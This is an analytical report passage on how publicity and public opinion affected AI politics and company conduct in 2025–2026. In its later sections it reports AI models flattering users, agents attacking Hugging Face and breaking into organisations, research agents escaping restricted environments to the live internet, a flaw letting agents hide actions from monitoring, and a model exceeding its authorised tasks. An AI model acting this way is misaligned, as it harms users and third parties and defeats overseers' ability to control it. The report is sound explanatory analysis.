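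The exit poll gives another reason to doubt that campaigning on data centres persuaded many people to vote on the issue. In Texas and Ohio, where leading Democrats had made data centres central to their campaigns, 57% and 55% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or major, compared with 53% in Mississippi. If many had been persuaded, we might expect a larger difference, though voters in Mississippi also saw national news.

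Party loyalty was stronger than opposition to data centres for many voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans who voted did not want a new data centre in their area, yet they mostly chose Republican candidates.

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were "AI boosters" and concluded that boosters were the most likely to lose. But that conclusion depends on how many Republicans in vulnerable seats were boosters. If, hypothetically, 80% were, we would expect 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters, and 13 would be almost no evidence that boosters were more likely to lose. A better test would compare each candidate's result with the party's earlier vote in the same district, then see whether boosters did worse than other Republicans in similar seats.

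### When only data centres were on the ballot

Local ballot measures are much clearer evidence because voters decided on data centres separately from candidates. The Free Press Journal reports a count of 41 measures in ten states, with voters siding against the industry in all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Other trackers give slightly different totals, partly because some places were still counting votes.

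These places were not a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where people have already organised against a project, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. The measures also ranged from outright bans to advisory votes that officials may ignore. But 40 wins out of 41, together with the 76% of voters in NBC's poll who opposed a data centre in their own community, leave little doubt that the industry has failed to persuade voters in many places.

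Politicians had noticed the public's anger before election day. In 2025, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that some permits were still being issued, and the state shut down the automatic system that issued them. This is good evidence that public anger can move a politician who started on the other side. It also shows why people need to check whether an announcement has taken effect. Abbott still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium on construction.

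PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorship in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The new governors could turn that opposition into state rules.

Rules about where companies can build data centres don't directly control the AI models that run inside them. The attack on Hugging Face would have been just as possible from a data centre that complied with such rules. Restrictions could slow AI development if they reduced the total computing power available, and some people who fear extinction from AI would welcome that. But companies can build elsewhere, and the Cato Institute cites Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as an example.

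### Why AI has not strongly divided voters

Politicians can gain from an issue that sets their supporters against the other party's. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) investigated why AI had not become such an issue, using an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024.

They randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. Participants then answered questions about policy and could choose one of three Change.org petitions to sign, each matching one of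 the statements.

Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No clear change |

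The warning therefore increased demand for government action without making people more willing to sign anything. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but their results support this only for the optimistic and balanced statements. The paper's title alone could mislead campaigners into thinking that the warnings had discouraged people from acting.

On balance, the statements also brought people's opinions closer together. They changed opinions most among people who had started with the opposite view, and people who signed became less likely to choose one of the two extreme petitions. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain politicians' caution, because a party gains little from a strong position when most voters are in the middle and nobody knows who will win or lose from AI. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two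 months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website. They had to wait until the end of the survey to follow the link, which probably discouraged some of them.

The experiment used an invented politician, so it can't show how voters respond once they learn where their own party stands. Since then, real parties have given them plenty of signals. Trump called the danger a hoax, and many Democrats campaigned against technology companies. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused "tech titans" of building bunkers while they warned that their own products might cause human extinction. Ossoff was attacking billionaires as much as explaining a danger, and a Republican who dislikes him may now find the warning less believable.

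A survey from a year later still found wide agreement on regulation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg report on a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. They showed people pairs of invented proposals that varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, and whether they placed themselves on the left or the right made no difference.

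The level of risk people saw in AI did make a difference. That could let parties divide voters later, because Democrats already rate several of AI's risks higher than Republicans do. For now, majorities in both parties want more regulation, though the Democratic majorities are larger.

### From bills to binding duties

The AI industry's worst defeat in Congress was over a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the industry wanted. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senator Chris Murphy told Weigel that people want AI but also "want to be protected from abuse", and Anton Leicht likewise thinks the senators were responding to public opinion.

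Public concern probably helped defeat the ban, but so did other pressures. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had objected to it, and state officials rarely like losing powers to the federal government. Opposition was also weaker than the final vote suggests, since Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn collapsed. The ban's supporters tried again that autumn, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

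Defeating the ban left states free to impose duties on AI companies, though it imposed none itself. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. Following a published plan was previously voluntary, but a large developer that ignores its plan now breaks the law.

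The history of SB 53 suggests that expert advice and compromise did more than public pressure to get it passed. After vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Wiener then rewrote SB 53 around their recommendations, which emphasised openness and incident reporting, and Anthropic endorsed it. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI barely changed between the veto and the signing of SB 53.

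Soares and a friend disagreed about why SB 1047 failed. The friend thought a milder bill might have become law, and a year later one did, SB 53. Soares could fairly answer that SB 53 is too weak for the danger he describes. It doesn't require companies to get the state's permission to train or release a model, and its fines stop at $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

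New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Legislators passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Public support may have made the bill harder to veto, but Hochul was still able to weaken it.

The table separates those laws from two measures that attracted attention but do not legally bind anyone.

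| Measure | Status in November 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow safety plans and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Not law | Would ban the development of superintelligence |
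| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Companies promise internal controls and outside audits, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise |

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares want from American law. The midterms improved its prospects less than the scale of the Democratic victory suggests. CBS News projected that Democrats would hold at least 55 seats in the new Senate, but most bills need 60 votes there to overcome determined opposition, and the president can veto them. Casar said after the election that Democrats must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", which is a much broader aim than a ban on superintelligence.

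Those obstacles also protect state laws. In a statement, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, warned people who want strict rules that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. His own side would also need 60 votes for a national law that overrides California's and New York's. Both networks may therefore find it easier to block each other in Congress than to pass the law they want, which would leave the states to write most of the rules.

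The timing of the White House accord fits public alarm better than the timing of the state laws does. Trump called the danger a hoax on 14 September, and on 29 September he signed an agreement on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Associated Press. Voters may have influenced this, since the election was five weeks away. But several of the companies had been asking for restraint, and a voluntary agreement can also be a way to avoid a law. The agreement would improve safety only if companies changed what they do because of it.

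### The British campaign

ControlAI has tried to win over British parliamentarians one at a time, and more than 110 now support its campaign, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. That is fewer than one in ten members of the two houses of Parliament, but it is a large number for a cause that many politicians considered eccentric a few years ago.

The signatories' statement is milder than ControlAI's aims. They note that leading scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and warn that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security. They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. They did not commit to supporting a ban on superintelligence or to voting for any particular bill.

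The campaigners were asking ministers to keep a promise from the Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto. But the government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for a comprehensive AI law.

The government delayed the bill more because of its other aims than because it was unaware of the danger. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had put the bill off to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which musicians and technology companies were fighting over bitterly. Ministers also hoped that AI companies would invest in Britain. The government controls most of the time for debating legislation in the House of Commons, so members who support a bill can rarely pass it against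 the government's wishes.

More than a hundred British lawmakers have heard about the risk and signed a statement, but the law has not changed. This counts against ControlAI's view that the main problem is lawmakers not having heard about the risk. PauseAI's story of the European legislator who believes the briefing but does nothing describes the British case better, though many British signatories did take the small public risk of adding their names. No one will know whether they would take a larger risk, such as voting against their own party, until someone introduces a bill.

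## Has publicity changed what AI companies do?

AI companies can change a product without waiting for a parliament to vote. Microsoft and OpenAI each changed a chatbot within days of a public outcry, and Meta deleted some of its chatbot rules before Reuters published them. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training in 2026, but publicity is a less obvious cause there because they had already made alarming discoveries of their own.

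A change that follows bad press may have been coming anyway. The table covers the four cases where publicity came before the change, and shows what each company knew beforehand, what it did first and what happened later.

| Case | What the company knew | First change | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023 | A user had complained of similar behaviour three months earlier | Strict limit on conversations, within days | Microsoft raised the limit sixfold by June |
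| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers thought the new version felt wrong | Withdrawal, beginning within three days | The version that replaced it also flattered users |
| ChatGPT and teenagers, August 2025 | An employee had found dangerous answers in 2020 | Alerts for parents and other protections, over several months | Tests found improvement, but a weakness in long conversations |
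| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Senior staff had approved the rules | Deletion of the worst passages, before publication | Meta added further restrictions in 2026 |

### Bing's hostile chatbot

Microsoft opened its new Bing search engine, with a built-in chatbot, to a limited group of users in early February 2023. In long conversations the chatbot could turn hostile or strange. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

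Microsoft had admitted to a problem the night before Roose's column appeared, according to GeekWire's dates. It reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, that chats of 15 or more questions could produce answers in the wrong tone. It thought that long chats confused the model and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft said most users would never run into the problem, and it was considering a tool for starting afresh. The day after the column, it limited everyone to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. Microsoft already knew about the fault, but the outcry probably pushed it from considering a reset tool to imposing strict limits.

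An earlier warning had no such effect. Mollman (2023) reports in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 about insults from a chatbot called Sydney. Mollman could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was the codename of an earlier chat feature, which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". A customer had apparently discovered it three months before, but Microsoft still launched the new chatbot. Perhaps nobody with the power to delay the launch had read the forum.

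Microsoft raised the strict limit to six exchanges the following Tuesday, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, and to 30 by 1 June, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. That allowed conversations twice as long as those in which Microsoft had first noticed trouble, so any lasting protection had to come from changes to the chatbot itself.

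### ChatGPT's flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised everything they wrote, including a mock business plan for a "soggy cereal cafe". OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

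The company traced the fault to several changes that had each looked harmless. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. People often like agreeable answers, and the new reward weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check.

OpenAI and its employees give different accounts of what the company knew. The company says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in hands-on testing, although some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". It launched the update because people in a small trial liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, three of whom said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch. On either account, OpenAI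 put users' approval ahead of its testers' doubts, then reversed that decision within days of public ridicule.

OpenAI only partly fixed the problem. It described the March version it restored as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let bad behaviour block a launch. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

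The same kind of pressure later brought back a riskier model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less inclined to agree with delusions. So many people protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

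OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says developers could still build it into their own products. The company's stated reason was falling use. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had also admitted in internal meetings that they found the model's harmful effects hard to contain. By then doctors had linked it to psychotic delusions, and more than 20,000 people had signed petitions to keep it. Publicity had brought both the concerns about harm and the demands for the model's return to OpenAI's attention, and the company had gone along with those demands for six months.

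### Protections for teenagers

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued OpenAI in August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Over the next three months, it began searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, and alerting parents if their children seemed to be planning to hurt themselves.

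Some OpenAI staff had anticipated this kind of danger. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, asked an earlier model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But the company didn't know how often such conversations happened, partly because its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for users in distress.

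Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, presented his team's plans for protecting vulnerable users to colleagues in June, two months before the Raines sued, so the lawsuit did not start the safety work. The suit and its coverage probably sped it up, and the alerts for parents fit the Raine case closely enough to suggest a connection.

The changes seem to have helped. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media tested GPT-5 in October 2025 and found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems. It still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation, a weakness OpenAI had admitted to in August. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

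Lawsuits can also maintain pressure after reporters move on, because lawyers can demand internal documents and courts can award damages. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. In February 2026, a California judge decided to combine 13 cases involving suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. These are allegations, and it may take years for the combined cases to establish how far ChatGPT was responsible.

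Meta provides the clearest evidence that publicity can change a company's conduct. Reuters obtained Meta's internal chatbot rules, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. According to the Reuters investigation, carried by Global News, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after receiving questions from Reuters.

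In a letter to Meta about the Reuters findings, Senator Ed Markey said he had warned the company in 2023 about the dangers of AI chatbots for minors, and complained that it had disregarded him. His earlier warning had received less publicity than the Reuters findings.

Meta's later restrictions went beyond the deleted passages. In January 2026 it announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities, until a revised version was ready, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026) describes a July plan to warn parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that in October Meta began letting parents see the topics their children discuss with its AI app, but not the conversations.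 Meta was still adding protections more than a year after the article, though lawsuits and new laws on children's safety gave it other reasons to do so.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI had more direct evidence of danger when it paused training in 2026. On 20 July, the day it concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, it shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It later stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

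OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the attack itself, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. The company used the time to isolate its test systems from the internet and monitor its models more closely. It estimates that the monitoring, which customers never see, adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, a substantial expense.

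The pause was narrower than many headlines implied. In a newsletter that week, OpenAI described slowing "some of our most advanced training runs", and it later said its largest run had restarted on 28 August. Still, Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

The timing suggests that internal findings mattered more than public opinion. OpenAI shut down the training service on the day of its discovery, and most people in Engagious' discussion groups still hadn't heard of the attack in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, head of the technology company Every, who says researchers were worried because the problem was "more long-term and widespread" than they had thought. Shipper doesn't work at OpenAI, so this is second-hand. Publicity could still have mattered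 through customers, investors and officials, who follow such news more closely than most voters do. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew who was responsible, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep quiet.

A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI set teams of agents to look for other ways out, and some escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

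On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had restarted training about three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

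Internal tests also seem to have stopped a product release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks. Outsiders could not have complained about a model they had never used. But publicity may have made the worrying test result harder to ignore, because OpenAI was already in the news for losing control of its agents and would have had good reason to fear another incident.

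Anthropic, like OpenAI, found a fault in its own work before pausing some of it. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

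### Who is asking for a slowdown, and why

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would not have to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Public concern about jobs was rising at the time. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Public opinion about the pace of AI had hardly moved since February, so it can't explain the change in Anthropic's position.

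Competition explains the February change better, because a company that stops alone loses business to its rivals. The same reasoning can lead a company to support a slowdown that applies to everyone. That support could come from sincere concern about a race or from a wish to avoid falling behind.

By September, other people in the industry had called for coordination. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, AI company employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune reports that several leading safety experts signed it and that it called for countries to coordinate the pace of development. When OpenAI described its August pause as "pacing model development", Fortune noted the similar wording. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that companies and countries should start building tools for coordinating the pace of AI. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the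 Frontier*, also used similar language.

In the essay, Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first of these regardless of what other companies did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

Some evidence suggests that these appeals were a response to public pressure. Amodei published his essay days after Coxon's resignation. By then the attack on Hugging Face was also well known among people who follow the industry. But the employees' letter came in July, before most of the public knew much about the attack. What the signatories had learned about the technology at work explains their letter better than public pressure does.

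The evidence that the appeals shaped public debate is stronger. Most Americans in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news of companies' calls for restraint. The word "pacing" also appeared in the letter and then in OpenAI's announcement and Amodei's title, which suggests that employees influenced how their leaders talked, though companies can adopt a word much more easily than they can give up a training run.

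Commercial motives are harder to rule out. A coordinated slowdown could protect companies that are already ahead, and admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than a long pause would be. But OpenAI says its new security measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and it stopped work before its competitors had agreed to do the same. A more revealing test of either company would be whether it supported a binding limit that held back its own next model while a rival caught up.

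### Why visible faults are easier to correct

In April 2025, anyone with an account could ask ChatGPT a silly question and post its flattering answer, and other users could repeat the test. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version, and could then check whether the complaints stopped. Bing's limit on chat length was almost as simple a fix, and it affected relatively few people because, according to Microsoft, most found the answers they wanted within five exchanges.

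Harm in private conversations is less visible. A stranger can't easily discover that a teenager has spent weeks discussing suicide with a chatbot, and a single test question won't reveal a fault that develops over hundreds of messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the New York Times had uncovered nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's own analysis of a sample of conversations found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. The two figures measure different things, but they show that journalists looking for individual cases could have found only a small part of the problem.

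Dangers inside a laboratory are even harder for outsiders to find. The public could not have tested the September research model or noticed the configuration error in its environment. Even METR and Redwood, which had special access, had not verified OpenAI's repairs. OpenAI also has to judge how much safety is enough. If users stop complaining about flattery, it has some evidence that the fix worked, but a month without an escape may mean only that the agents have not yet found the next weakness.

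The cost of a remedy also matters. A company can withdraw one version of a chatbot and keep selling its other products, but delaying its most capable model may help a competitor. Publicity is therefore most likely to succeed when people can see the fault, fixing it costs the company little, and users want it fixed. Users may not want a fix even when the danger is well known, as GPT-4o's return shows.

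### When openness brings bad press

Publicity can also hurt companies that disclose their own incidents. Suppose two companies each have ten serious incidents in a year, and outsiders discover two at each. If the first company discloses all ten and the second discloses none, the first will appear five times as dangerous. Its managers may reasonably question whether to be as open the next year.

OpenAI was late to notify Australia about an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fear of bad press could explain the delay, but so could the time needed to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since the Hugging Face attack and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. To tell concealment from slow investigation, Australian officials would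 need to know when OpenAI's staff first understood the incident and who decided when to report it.

Public attention has not entirely silenced AI companies. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have separately disclosed cases in which their models escaped from test environments. Once one company has admitted to such a problem, another may find it less damaging to do the same, and may fear looking worse if someone else reveals it first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the public needs to understand how the company's most capable systems are developing, and outsiders can hold OpenAI to that principle when the news is embarrassing.

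A legal duty to report incidents puts honest companies at less of a disadvantage, because their rivals can no longer legally stay quiet. California already requires companies to report the most serious incidents, and New York soon will. But companies can report only what they notice, and before the summer of 2026 OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test in which a model could use tools.
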